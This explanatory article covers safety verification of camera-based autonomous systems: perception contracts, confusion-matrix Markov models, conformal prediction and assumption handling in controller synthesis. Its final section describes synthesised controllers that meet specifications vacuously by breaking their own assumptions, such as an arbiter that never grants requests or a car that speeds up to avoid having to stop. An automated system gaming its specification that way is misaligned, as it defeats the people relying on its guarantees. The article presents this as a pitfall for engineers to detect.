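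*V* = √(*y*² + *θ*²),

which is zero when the car is on the centre line and parallel to it. In its strict form, the invariant requires that *V* never increase.

No real network can meet this strict invariant near the centre line. If the car is 2 cm to the right of the line and the estimate puts it 2 cm to the left, the controller steers right and *V* rises, although the car is in no danger. Hsieh and colleagues had met the same difficulty in their earlier study of this system, where their error bounds fitted the network badly in some of the safest positions. Astorga and colleagues therefore relaxed the invariant to

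next *V* ≤ max(*V*, 1),

so that *V* may rise as long as it does not exceed 1. This is still enough for safety. The car starts at most 1.2 m from the centre line and at most 15° off course, so *V* starts at 1.23 or less and can never exceed 1.23. The car then stays within 1.23 m of the line, and it counts as leaving the lane only at 2 m. That limit applies to a single point, which Hsieh and colleagues place at the middle of the front axle, so half the car would be over the line before the formal requirement failed.

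One of the contracts that Perceptor found covers cars that are 0.6 to 1.2 m left of the centre line and heading back towards it at 6° to 9°. Let *a* be the amount by which the estimate understates how far left the car is, and *b* the amount by which it understates how far left the car is pointing. The contract is

if *a* + *b* < 0.163, then *b* < 0.132;

otherwise, *a* + *b* < 0.415 and *y* + *θ* + *θ̂* ≥ 0.859,

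where *θ̂* is the estimated heading. If the heading estimate is correct, the last inequality holds only when the car is at least 1.06 m from the line, so the contract allows larger errors in distance only there. It sets no limit on errors in the other direction. An estimate that puts the car much too far left makes the controller steer harder to the right, towards the centre line. The braking car's contract is one-sided for a similar reason.

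### Lane tracking and crop rows

The training data consisted of 24,144 simulated images of three road types in day and dawn lighting, each with its true values and LaneNet's estimates. Astorga and colleagues divided the car's possible positions and headings into 40 regions and looked for a separate contract for each. They called a region safe if every training estimate in it preserved the invariant, and unsafe otherwise. Relaxing the invariant raised the number of safe regions from 22 to 30.

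Some contracts used two features, the errors in distance and heading. Others used four, the true and estimated values of distance and heading, which lets the permitted error vary within a region.

| Invariant | Speed | Features | Contracts found in safe regions | Contracts found in unsafe regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2.8 m/s | 2 | 18 of 22 | 13 of 18 |
| Strict | 2.8 m/s | 4 | 19 of 22 | 12 of 18 |
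| Relaxed | 2.8 m/s | 2 | 30 of 30 | 8 of 10 |
| Relaxed | 2.8 m/s | 4 | 26 of 30 | 7 of 10 |
| Relaxed | 2.5 to 3.0 m/s | 2 | 28 of 30 | 8 of 10 |
| Relaxed | 2.5 to 3.0 m/s | 4 | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 |

The paper's text gives 30 of 30 safe regions for four features at constant speed, but its tables consistently give 26. The search failed to find contracts for the other four regions. Those contracts must exist, because Perceptor found a contract for each of the 30 regions that works at every speed from 2.5 to 3.0 m/s, which includes 2.8 m/s.

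To test how well the contracts generalise, the team simulated 800 more drives of 20 seconds, each with at least 400 pairs of true and estimated values. They defined precision as the share of pairs that a contract correctly classifies as harmless or harmful. With the relaxed invariant and four features, precision was 99.89% in safe regions and 88.57% in unsafe ones. With the strict invariant, precision in unsafe regions fell to 53.58%.

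A valid contract never accepts a harmful estimate, so it can err only by rejecting a harmless one. The 88.57% therefore means that the contracts were stricter than necessary for about one pair in nine. It does not measure how often LaneNet broke its contract, which is the subject of the theorem's fourth condition. The network certainly broke it sometimes in the unsafe regions. Astorga and colleagues state that the car as it stands is not safe. When the car is at the edge of the road and its camera faces away from the lane, the network often fails and the controller drives the car off the road.

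Checking estimates against a contract can still reveal a danger that a test drive would miss. In one simulated image, the car is in the rightmost of three lanes and drifting towards the middle one, but LaneNet detects only two lanes and places the car in the left one. At low speed the mistake does not break the invariant, so a tester who watched only the car's motion would see nothing wrong. The estimate violates the contract because the same mistake would break the invariant at a higher speed. This check takes 0.003 s but needs the true position, so it works only on a test track or elsewhere with equipment to measure it.

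The second experiment used a simulated farm robot that drives between rows of corn 0.76 m apart. The robot must not touch the plants. It also must not turn more than 30° from the row, because beyond that angle the camera faces the crop and the network fails. The safety requirement therefore keeps one of the network's assumptions true. Perceptor used 7,733 pairs to find four-feature contracts in all 14 safe regions and all 11 unsafe ones. In 400 test runs, the contracts' precision was 100% in safe regions and 99.49% in unsafe ones. With two features, Perceptor found contracts in only 4 of the 11 unsafe regions.

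### Finding the conditions in which a contract holds

In both experiments the researchers fixed the range of lighting and scenery in advance. If that range is too wide, the errors may be so large that no contract can both cover them and keep the system safe. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that narrows the range. The main example is a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. A network finds key points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation gives the aircraft's position from them. The aircraft begins its approach 2.3 km from touchdown and must stay inside a series of successively smaller boxes.

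For each true state, the contract gives a range of estimates with a centre and a radius. It must satisfy conformance, which means that the network's estimates fall within the range, and correctness, which means that the aircraft stays in the boxes whichever estimate in the range it receives. The algorithm fits a contract to sampled images and calculates every path the aircraft could then take. If some paths leave the boxes, it divides the starting positions into smaller groups, discards some of the lighting conditions and fits a new contract. It stops when it has either a correct contract or a set of starting positions and conditions from which the aircraft must leave the boxes.

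After 12 rounds, the algorithm had a contract and a set of lighting conditions under which it applied. The discarded conditions included very dim and very bright light, as expected, but also a patch of nearly ideal light in which glare from a low sun hid the key points. In some fairly dim scenes, the same low sun made the runway visible enough to land. Such an analysis would also reveal the low-sun condition that the braking car's supplier knew about, if the sun's angle were one of the variables.

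Li and colleagues aimed for 90% conformance, not 100%. To estimate it within a margin *ε*, with a probability of at most *δ* that the true figure is lower, they need

*n* = −ln *δ* / (2*ε*²)

samples. For *ε* = 0.01 and *δ* = 0.001 this gives about 34,500, and they used 40,000. Strictly, the formula applies to a contract fixed before sampling, whereas the algorithm fits the contract to the same samples. The measured conformance was 92.4%.

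The safety proof applies only to landings in which every estimate meets the contract. In 30 simulated landings under the retained conditions, 410 of 30,000 estimates violated it, an average of about 14 per landing. All 30 aircraft stayed in the boxes, although one left the set of paths the algorithm had calculated as possible. These test results are encouraging, but the proof does not cover the landings with violations. Under the discarded conditions, 8 of 10 landings failed, so the algorithm had found real weaknesses. In a second study, of a racing drone, the team lowered its target to 70% because the vision software was so sensitive.

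Two papers from 2025 also tie the permitted error to circumstances. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* sets statistical error bounds that vary with the system's state. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* builds a separate probabilistic model of perception for each environmental condition.

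An aircraft can stay inside a box without returning to its intended path after a disturbance. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, address this with a Lyapunov function, which measures how far a system is from where it should be. If the function keeps falling whenever the system is outside a target region, the system must converge to that region. A Lyapunov perception contract again gives a range of estimates for each true state, and the function must fall for every estimate in the range. In their landing example, the target region keeps the aircraft within 3.6 m of its reference path.

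If the function does not decrease everywhere, the algorithm removes some environmental conditions and fits a new contract. It outputs a contract and the operating conditions under which that contract makes the landing system stable. The team applied it to simulated images with varying light and sun angle, and to Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with varying light and snow. In both cases it found a set of conditions, but the set was too irregular for a data sheet to describe with one minimum and one maximum for each factor. The stability result still requires full conformance to the contract, and the team estimates conformance from samples.

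Boeing helped to fund this line of work. Quanta Magazine reported that the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the guarantees while landing a drone on an aircraft carrier, and that Boeing planned to try them on an experimental aeroplane.

### From an estimate back to the truth

A running vehicle has only the estimate, but it can use the relation in reverse to bound the true value. The braking car's controller already does this. In daylight, an estimate of 38 m means the obstacle is between 35 and 41 m away, and the controller brakes because the obstacle could be only 35 m away.

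Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, train a small neural network to make this inference. The network takes the vehicle's state and the estimate and returns an ellipsoid that should contain the true value with high probability. Training penalises ellipsoids that miss the true value. It also penalises large ones, because an ellipsoid the size of the room would always contain the true value but would be too imprecise to use.

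They tested the method on a real quadcopter that had to land within 5 cm of the centre of a pad, measured along each horizontal axis. Ordinary vision software located a printed marker on the pad, and most of the error came from camera images lagging behind the system that tracked the quadcopter. If the ellipsoid was small enough to fit in the landing zone, the quadcopter landed. Otherwise it moved closer and measured again. It landed correctly in all 10 trials, whereas a version that accepted every estimate succeeded once.

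The ellipsoids missed the true position in 0.19% of measurements. Sun and colleagues describe a test of about 300 measurements, in which a single miss would be about 0.33%, so one of the two figures must be wrong. A more important result is that the miss rate rose to 11.05% when they increased the camera's buffer, a software setting that determines how many images wait in a queue, from one image to five. The contract's inputs don't show the buffer size, so a technician who changed it could invalidate the contract without any warning from the quadcopter.

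Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, apply the same idea to a simulated car that keeps its lane and its distance from the car ahead. For each estimate, their software generates a set of true states that could have produced it and gives the controller the riskiest one, just as the braking car treats a report of 38 m as 35 m.

The team simulated 54 scenarios, combining three roads, three controllers and six kinds of weather, five of them chosen to be difficult. Every drive was safe with perfect perception, but with the real vision networks all 45 drives in difficult weather ended in a collision or outside the lane. The correction made 33 of them safe and lengthened the drives by only 2.8% on average. In the other 12, the true state was at some point outside the generated set, so the theorem's assumption did not hold. On test data the set contained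 the true state 91.2% of the time. The correction can therefore be useful even without full conformance.

### What the images leave out

These tests used rendered images, except for the quadcopter's flights and the Google Earth views. Simulators supply the true distance for every image without separate measurement, but the resulting percentages apply to the simulator's roads and weather. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents image datasets for automated landing, finds that other studies of landing by camera typically rely on proprietary data or a single simulator and rarely describe their operating conditions in detail.

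A larger sample does not help with a factor that nobody varies. Miao and colleagues assume that experts have listed the dominant environmental factors, and in its published results the first landing study varied only ambient light and the sun's angle. A contract from that study gives no information about a runway with fresh tyre marks or a lorry parked on it. The error band covers the known unknowns, as Mitra's phrase suggests, but an unknown unknown can produce an error of any size. Dragos Margineantu, a Boeing technologist who works with Mitra's team, told Quanta Magazine that most errors come from things people wrongly think they know.

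Some researchers replace part of the sampling with calculation. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) computes bounds on all the images a camera could record from a continuous range of positions in a digital scene, including those between sampled positions. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, also analyse the vision network itself. They replace the camera with a second network that generates an image for each state and lighting condition, then calculate what the whole system can do with any image this generator can produce.

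Akinwande and colleagues test their method on emergency braking before a stationary obstacle, using 10,000 combinations of a distance range and a speed range. For greyscale images from an existing generator, they proved 6,536 combinations safe and found a failure in each of the other 3,464. The best earlier method had left 38% undecided. For colour images from their own generator, they have decided more than 80%. The images measure only 32 by 32 pixels, and the greyscale analysis took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. The method removes the need to sample the vision network's errors, but the generator is a network trained on simulated images, and they note that no formal guarantee connects it to a real camera.

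For a few objects, engineers can specify which images show which distance. In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) consider flat objects of known shape, such as stop signs and runway markings. From the shape and the camera's specifications, they calculate the ideal black-and-white image for any camera position and use these images to train a network with a certified limit on its error. They criticise perception contracts for offering only probabilistic guarantees. Their limit holds if the whole object is visible, if clearly different camera positions produce different images, and if the real image differs from the ideal one in no more than a set number of pixels. Snow on a stop sign could violate the last condition. The method would not work for most of what the braking car's detector must find, because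 pedestrians and sofas are not flat and have no standard shape.

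## Stating how often a component fails

The error of a network that has to find pedestrians and sofas will sometimes exceed any useful limit, so a supplier may instead state how often the network is right. Burgio and colleagues left open how to calculate the accuracy of a whole vehicle from such figures. No formula can do this for emergency braking, because the figures don't show how failures cluster in time.

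### Misses that come together

Suppose the braking car's detector misses the obstacle in 1% of frames. A miss means that it reports no obstacle, or a distance more than 3 m from the true one. If misses are independent of one another, the probability that it misses five given frames in a row is

0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰.

At ten frames a second, such a run would occur about once in 32 years of driving with an obstacle constantly in view. If instead a low sun causes all the misses, by blinding the detector throughout one approach in every hundred, the probability of missing the same five frames is 1%. That is a hundred million times higher, although the detector is still 99% accurate.

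Most detectors probably lie between these extremes. In the table, the overall miss rate is always 1%, and only the probability that a miss is followed by another miss changes.

| Probability of a miss straight after a miss | Probability of missing five given frames in a row |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.00000001% |
| 50% | 0.06% |
| 90% | 0.7% |
| 100% (whole approaches) | 1% |

A supplier can estimate the left-hand column from recordings of whole approaches, but not from a shuffled collection of single images. The integrator needs a failure rate per encounter, meaning one approach to one obstacle, which cannot be calculated from a rate per frame alone.

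### A limit on consecutive misses

The supplier could instead promise that, in daylight and within 80 m, the detector never misses more than five frames in a row. In all other frames, the reported distance is within 3 m of the true distance, as before.

The braking threshold of 38 m is now too low. Call the new threshold *T*. In the last good frame before the controller orders braking, the report is above *T*, so the obstacle is more than *T* − 3 metres away. Five misses may follow. The next good frame then comes 0.6 s after the last one, and the car travels 12 m in that time. It travels another 8 m during the remaining 0.4 s of delay, and the brakes need 25 m. The car therefore stops in time if

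*T* − 3 − 12 − 8 ≥ 25, so *T* ≥ 48 m.

Without misses, good frames are 0.1 s or 2 m apart, and the same sum gives a braking threshold of 38 m. Each tolerated miss adds 2 m, so five add 10 m. The car will then sometimes brake when the obstacle is 51 m away, and the proof covers only obstacles that are already in its path when the car is 45 m away, rather than 35 m. The controller must also keep braking once it has started, because a missed frame could otherwise make it release the brakes. An integrator who dislikes the earlier braking could keep the 38 m threshold and limit the car to just under 17 m/s (61 km/h).

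A detector that misses every second frame meets this requirement with an accuracy of only 50%, and the car stops in time, whereas the detector blinded by low sun violates it despite being 99% accurate. A supplier might be unable to guarantee that a neural network will never have a longer run of missed frames, and only able to state how rarely one occurs. That weaker statement would still describe the relevant event, though supporting it takes a great deal of testing if the rate is very low.

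Engineers can write such requirements in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions on how measured quantities change over time. The supplier's promise becomes the condition that every window of six frames contains at least one good report. In *ROVER*, Sakano, An and colleagues (2025) use this logic to assess robots whose software a regulator cannot inspect. They argue that failure rates and other aggregate figures do not distinguish a brief, recoverable violation from a sustained one. Their method scores how far each run satisfies or violates a rule, so it can report the worst violation as well as how often violations occur. They used the scores to guide how they retrained two driving programs, one in a racing game and one for a mobile robot. Across six rules, the share of runs that complied rose by 43.8% on average, but the worst violation became milder for only three.

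### From a confusion matrix to a model of the whole system

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which errors a network makes. A confusion matrix is more informative because it counts how often the network gave each answer for each true state. Developers routinely compute one, and *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) uses it to calculate how likely a whole system is to fail.

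Their subject is TaxiNet, a 24-layer network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. From each camera image, TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading relative to it. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and must not turn more than 35° from it. The team sorted the distances into five ranges and the headings into three, then ran the network on 11,108 images with known true values. The counts for heading were:

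| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 | 91 | 0 |
| Straight | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 |
| Right | 211 | 744 | 1,017 |

Overall, 70% of the estimates are correct, but the figure is 96% for aircraft pointing left and only 52% for those pointing right. Dividing each count by its row total gives a probability. For an aircraft pointing straight ahead, the network estimates "straight" with probability 4,748 / 7,035 = 0.675, "left" with probability 0.304 and "right" with probability 0.021.

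These probabilities go into a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present state. At each step the model draws an estimate from the row for the aircraft's true state. The controller chooses an action on the basis of that estimate, and a simple model of the aircraft's motion gives the next state. Several estimates can lead to the same action, so the probability of moving from state *s* to state *s*′ is

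*P*(*s*, *s*′) = the sum of the probabilities, given *s*, of all estimates that make the controller take the aircraft to *s*′.

Multiplying out the published figures, which treat errors in distance and heading as independent, shows that an aircraft on the centre line and pointing straight ahead has a 61% probability of correctly going straight on, 27% of turning right and 12% of turning left. The 61% includes about 4.5 percentage points from cases in which two errors cancel out, because the network places the aircraft to the right of the line but pointing left, and the controller responds by going straight. After a wrong right turn, the aircraft is right of the line and pointing right, and there is a 3.7% probability that the controller turns it right again, which breaks the heading limit. An aircraft that starts in the ideal position therefore has a probability of about 1% of breaking the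 limit within two steps. The probabilistic model checker used here, PRISM, performs the same calculation over all paths and many more steps.

The model is coarse, since one turn moves the aircraft into the next range of distances and headings. The probabilities are also estimates from a finite sample, so Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the results, but they could not go beyond four steps within the two-hour limit. To get that far, they left out transitions that never occurred in the data, such as mistaking a left heading for a right one, although the absence of these errors from 2,101 images does not show that they are impossible.

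### Errors that persist from one image to the next

The Markov chain tracks the aircraft's position but not the network's past errors, so each step draws a new error independently of the previous image. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that this assumes a fixed distribution of images and test images that are independent samples from it. But two images taken a moment apart show the same taxiway in the same light, so if the network misreads one, it is likely to misread the next.

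The assumption affects their results for a safeguard they added, a set of rules that use the activity of the network's neurons to identify images on which TaxiNet is likely to be wrong. The safeguard therefore requires access to the network's internals. Of the 11,108 images, 82.1% pass the check, and accuracy for heading rises from 70% to 76% on those that do. If an image fails, the system takes another, and it aborts after ten failures in a row. If the images are independent, the probability of ten failures is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. The team takes this very low probability of aborting as a sign that the safeguard works well, but the figure depends on independence, and in fog all ten images might fail.

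*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* treats lighting as a cause of error that persists, holding it constant for 20 steps at a time. It divides the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and builds a confusion matrix for each group. TaxiNet's accuracy for heading is 91.25% in bright images and 53.87% in dark ones. The paper then calculates the worst-case probability that the aircraft breaks a limit within 40 steps, assuming at least a 90% probability that it starts on the line and pointing straight.

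| Lighting over 40 steps | Worst-case probability of breaking a limit |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| One matrix for all images | 30.7% |

Using the single matrix in the last row is equivalent to sampling new lighting conditions at every step. The resulting 30.7% is about ten times too high for a bright taxiway and much too low for a dark one.

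The paper proves a general bound for journeys in which nobody can predict the light. If the probability of failure in each 20-step stretch is at most *ε*, whatever the light, and surviving one stretch leaves the aircraft in a condition where the same limit applies to the next, then the probability of failure over *k* stretches is at most 1 − (1 − *ε*)*ᵏ*. For TaxiNet, the paper finds a suitable condition with *ε* = 0.306. The bound after ten stretches is 97%, which is correct but gives an operator almost no assurance. The paper advises caution about the high error probabilities because the models are so abstract.

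### What to count

A confusion matrix depends on what its makers choose to count. Badithela's thesis chapter *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* examines this for a car that must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is waiting and must not stop otherwise. The data come from nuScenes, a public collection of city driving recordings, and from a detector that works on laser scans. The chapter builds a separate matrix for each 10 m of distance because the detector's performance changes as the car approaches.

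If every pedestrian is counted separately, the detector correctly labels 5,443 of the 8,222 pedestrians between 11 and 20 m away, or 66%. But a car that has to stop for a group only needs to detect that someone is there. In scenes where pedestrians are the only objects in that band, the detector finds at least one pedestrian in 381 of 492, or 77%. This figure can overstate performance because detecting a pedestrian behind the car also counts as a success, so the chapter then counts detections separately in patches about as wide as a car.

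The detector that finds the most pedestrians is not always the best choice either, because it also tends to report more pedestrians who are not there, and the car then breaks the rule against stopping for nothing. The best balance between missed and false detections depends on the requirement and on the controller, and a table of detection rates includes neither.

The chapter leaves the tracking of errors over successive frames to future work, and in its Markov chain the detector makes a new observation at each step. If misses were independent, the 66% figure would imply only a 0.4% chance of missing a given pedestrian five times in a row. For someone half hidden behind a parked van, the true probability could be close to 100%.

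### Restricting the sequence of estimates

Engineers can avoid probabilities by working out which sequences of estimates are safe. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) analyse the TaxiNet controller together with the model of the aircraft's motion, and allow the network's estimates to be arbitrarily wrong. An algorithm removes every sequence of estimates that could lead to a violation. The remaining sequences define the weakest assumption about the network's output that keeps the aircraft safe.

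In the smallest version, with three ranges of distance and three of heading, the controller and aircraft together have 99 states and the assumption has only seven. Under this assumption, the network may report "on the line and straight" forever. It may also keep reporting "left of the line and pointing right", even if that is false, because the controller gives the same command, to go straight. If an estimate causes a right turn from the starting position, the next estimate must cause a left turn, because in this coarse model any other command takes the aircraft outside its limits. This rule resembles the limit on consecutive misses in the braking car, but the algorithm derives it automatically. With 303 possible outputs, the algorithm took 82 seconds to produce an assumption with 301 states, compared with 92,709 for the controller and aircraft.

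This assumption refers only to estimates, so a monitor can check it while the aircraft is running, without knowing the true position. The system aborts as soon as the network violates the assumption. Within the model, this guarantees that the aircraft stays within its limits, however bad the network is. The guarantee also requires a known starting position and an aircraft that moves as the model predicts. A gust of wind or a wet surface could make it move differently.

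The frequency of errors now determines how often the system aborts. Using error rates from the 11,108 images, Păsăreanu and colleagues found that the probability of an abort approaches 100% as the journey gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. Aborting is better than leaving the taxiway, but an airline would still want to know how often it will happen.

The same method can produce requirements for testing single images, if the assumption also refers to the aircraft's true position. For example, when the aircraft is far to the right and pointing right, the network is allowed to report that it is on the line and pointing right, because the controller will still turn left. Boeing has used such requirements to help specify what the network must do.

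### Designing a controller around the errors

Once engineers have measured the errors, they can also adapt the controller to them. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this called DeepDECS. The main example is a simulated robot that travels between waypoints and may meet another moving machine. At each waypoint, a network predicts whether the robot is on a collision course, and the controller decides whether to go or wait. The robot must avoid collisions with a probability of at least 90% and should also finish quickly.

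DeepDECS sorts the network's predictions by whether they pass one or more checks. In the example, a prediction passes if the network's calibrated confidence is at least 80%. Of 49,000 test samples, 28,843 passed. When the network predicted a clear path, it was wrong in 0.7% of the samples that passed and in 4.0% of those that failed. A controller that receives the result of the check can go when the prediction is confident and wait more often when it is not. The software builds a Markov chain from separate confusion matrices for the two groups, then searches for waiting probabilities that satisfy the requirement and offer the best compromises between safety and speed.

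In the published figures, the robot meets another machine with probability 0.8 and is then on a collision course with probability 0.25, so it would collide 20% of the time if it never waited. If it waited whenever the network predicted a collision, it would collide about 3% of the time, provided each new prediction after a wait is independent of the last. The worked example does not follow the paper's formula, which uses the share of all collision courses that the network both recognised and passed with enough confidence. That share is 2,302 of 5,621, or 41%. The example divides 2,302 by only the 2,482 that passed and gives 93%.

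Calinescu and colleagues prove that if no controller can meet the requirements with perfect perception, none can meet them with the network. They also prove that an additional check never makes the best available controller worse. Both results assume that the test data represent what the robot will encounter. A replacement network has different errors, so it needs a new analysis. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) proposes building the new controller while the system is in use.

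### Conformal prediction

DeepDECS has to calibrate the network's confidence because the raw figure is typically a poor estimate of the probability that the network is right. *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) goes further and argues that a measure of uncertainty has meaning only through how the rest of the system uses it. The paper starts from a limit on how often the system may make costly decisions and derives how a module's stated uncertainty must relate to its actual error.

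Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, turns past errors into a bound on the next one. It requires no access to a network's internals and no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. For the braking car's detector, it works like this:

1. Collect 999 frames that played no part in training the network, and measure the true distance in each.
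2. Calculate the error |*r* − *d*| for each frame and sort the errors by size.
3. Take the 990th smallest error as the bound.

The next error will then lie within the bound with a probability of at least 99%. If the 999 old errors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It lies within the bound if its rank is 990 or lower, which has a probability of 990 / 1,000. For *n* calibration errors and a permitted failure rate *α*, the bound is the error with rank (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. Using the largest of the 999 errors as the bound gives 99.9%, and a higher probability requires more data.

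If the 990th error is 3 m, the supplier can attach a probability of 99% to its original promise. That 99% is an average over all the frames that might come next and all the calibration sets the supplier might have collected. For one particular set of 999 independent errors, the true figure is typically within about 0.3 percentage points of 99%. A more serious limitation is that the average doesn't show how often the detector fails in each situation. If 2% of frames have a low sun, the detector can exceed the bound in half of them and still stay within it in 99% of frames overall.

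Suppliers can reduce this problem by calibrating separately for each condition they can name and recognise. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* obtains its state-dependent error bounds this way.

The 99% also applies only to a single frame. Over the 22 frames between 80 m and 35 m, it guarantees only a 78% probability that all the errors lie within the bound, and it does not rule out five errors in a row exceeding the bound 1% of the time. A single new frame would be exchangeable with frames from 999 separate drives, but a run of frames from the same approach is not, because those frames resemble one another.

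It is better to calibrate on whole approaches. Suppose the supplier records 999 approaches under the intended operating conditions and notes the longest run of misses in each. If the 990th smallest of these 999 lengths is five, the probability that the next approach contains no run longer than five is at least 99%. With the 48 m threshold and the other assumptions of the proof, the car then stops in time in at least 99% of encounters. That is too low for a real car, but it limits how often the car collides, which an accuracy of 99% per frame does not. The guarantee requires exchangeability only between approaches, so frames within one approach may depend on each other in any way.

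### When conditions change

Even whole approaches stop being exchangeable when winter comes or a lens ages. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, remove the assumption by adjusting the bound during operation. Let *α* be the target failure rate and *α*ₜ the rate that the software uses to choose its bound at step *t*. Once the true value is available, errₜ is 1 if the error exceeded the bound and 0 if it did not. The software then sets

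*α*ₜ₊₁ = *α*ₜ + *γ*(*α* − errₜ),

where *γ* determines how fast it reacts. A failure lowers *α*ₜ, which widens the next bound, and each success narrows it slightly. For any sequence of data, even one that an adversary has chosen, the share of failures over *T* steps satisfies

|share of failures − *α*| ≤ (max(*α*₁, 1 − *α*₁) + *γ*) / (*γT*).

The proof adds up all the adjustments to show that the difference between the share of failures and *α* equals the total change in *α*ₜ divided by *γT*. This change cannot grow without limit. If *α*ₜ drops to zero or below, the software allows every value, so it cannot fail and *α*ₜ has to increase. If *α*ₜ reaches 1, the software allows no value, so it always fails and *α*ₜ has to decrease.

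For the braking car, take *α* = *α*₁ = 0.01 and *γ* = 0.005. The right-hand side is then 199 / *T*. The bound therefore guarantees a failure rate within 0.1 percentage points of the target after 199,000 frames, or five and a half hours with an obstacle in view. For the 22 frames of one approach, the right-hand side is about 9, so the bound does not restrict the failure rate, which cannot exceed 1 anyway.

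The guarantee also permits bounds that are too wide to use. Two failures in a row reduce *α*ₜ from 1% to 0.01%, and 999 calibration errors are too few to give a finite bound at that level. For the next 18 frames, the software can report only that the obstacle may be at any distance. A cautious controller would have to brake each time, and a car that stops whenever its detector briefly fails may be impractical in traffic.

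A long run of successes, by contrast, raises *α*ₜ. After 1,000 frames with tiny errors, it has gone from 1% to 6%, and the software would allow 12 failures in a row before it stopped giving a finite bound. The bound can therefore be too narrow when the car goes from an easy stretch of road to a difficult one.

All this depends on receiving the true value soon after each estimate. That is easiest when the software predicts movement, because the true position can be observed a moment later. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2023) use such delayed observations to adjust the predicted positions of moving objects. They test the method on a simulated drone that avoids a flying frisbee. The braking car can sometimes calculate an earlier distance from a later, closer measurement and the distance it has driven since. If the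 detector never reports a crate, the car may have no evidence of the true distance until it hits the crate.

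## What a system may do when an assumption fails

A component's failure rate or error bound applies only in the conditions where it was measured. Similarly, the braking car's proof holds only in daylight. If the car is still on the road at dusk, its specification no longer requires it to stop before an obstacle.

### Satisfied by any behaviour

Logicians write "if the assumptions hold, then the guarantees hold" as *A* → *G*, which is false only when *A* is true and *G* is false. If *A* is false, the statement is true whatever the system does. For example, if a car's specification assumes daylight, the car satisfies it at dusk whether it brakes late or accelerates into the obstacle.

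The same applies when someone runs a program without meeting its precondition. Binary search looks for a name in a list by repeatedly discarding the half that cannot contain it, which works only if the list is in alphabetical order. If the list is unsorted, the program may report that a name is missing when it is there, without violating its specification.

Engineers rarely exploit this freedom on purpose, but software can. In reactive synthesis, a program builds a controller from a specification. It treats the task as a game between the controller and its surroundings, which the controller wins if *A* → *G* is true whatever the surroundings do. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) shows how a controller can win this game and still be useless.

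A specification may require a flight control system to work correctly as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 101 arrive, that assumption is false, and a synthesised controller may stop serving all of them, including those it could have handled. It would be better to ignore only the last plane or respond a little more slowly.

An arbiter is a circuit that shares one resource between several clients. Suppose it has two clients and must grant every request, but never two at once. Its specification therefore assumes that the clients never make requests at the same moment. If they do so even once, the specification allows the arbiter to ignore all later requests. A synthesis program that optimizes for a small circuit may well produce such a design.

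A controller can also make the assumption false itself. Suppose an arbiter must grant each request in the next step. Its specification assumes that requests never stop coming and that no client repeats a request before receiving a grant. If the arbiter never grants anything, clients must either repeat a request or stop asking. Either breaks the assumption, so the arbiter meets its specification without granting any request. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises to win a match if no player gets injured, and then injures one in the last few minutes.

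The braking car's specification has the same weakness because it assumes a speed of at most 20 m/s. If a synthesised controller operated the accelerator as well as the brakes, it could speed up to 21 m/s and would then never have to stop. For such a controller, the speed limit should be a guarantee, not an assumption. Engineers can look for this mistake by checking whether the surroundings can satisfy the assumptions whatever the system does. The speed limit fails this check because nothing outside the car can enforce it.

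### Four goals for a controller

Correctness in the sense of *A* → *G* is only one of four goals that Bloem and colleagues propose:

- **Be correct.** Keep the guarantees if the assumptions hold.
- **Don't be lazy.** Keep the guarantees as well as possible in as many situations as possible, even when the assumptions do not hold.
- **Never give up.** If no controller can enforce the guarantees against every behaviour of the surroundings, keep them whenever the surroundings allow it.
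- **Cooperate.** If possible, allow or help the surroundings to satisfy the assumptions.

A lazy controller drops guarantees it could have enforced, while a controller that gives up drops guarantees it could not enforce in the worst case but might still have kept. For instance, the flight control system may be able to handle far more than 100 planes if they do not all signal an emergency at once.

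The goals correspond to different rankings of the four possible outcomes. In this table a higher number is better, and only the order within each column matters.

| Outcome | Plain *A* → *G* | Guarantees always rewarded | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions hold, guarantees hold | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Assumptions fail, guarantees hold | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Assumptions fail, guarantees fail | 1 | 1 | 0 |
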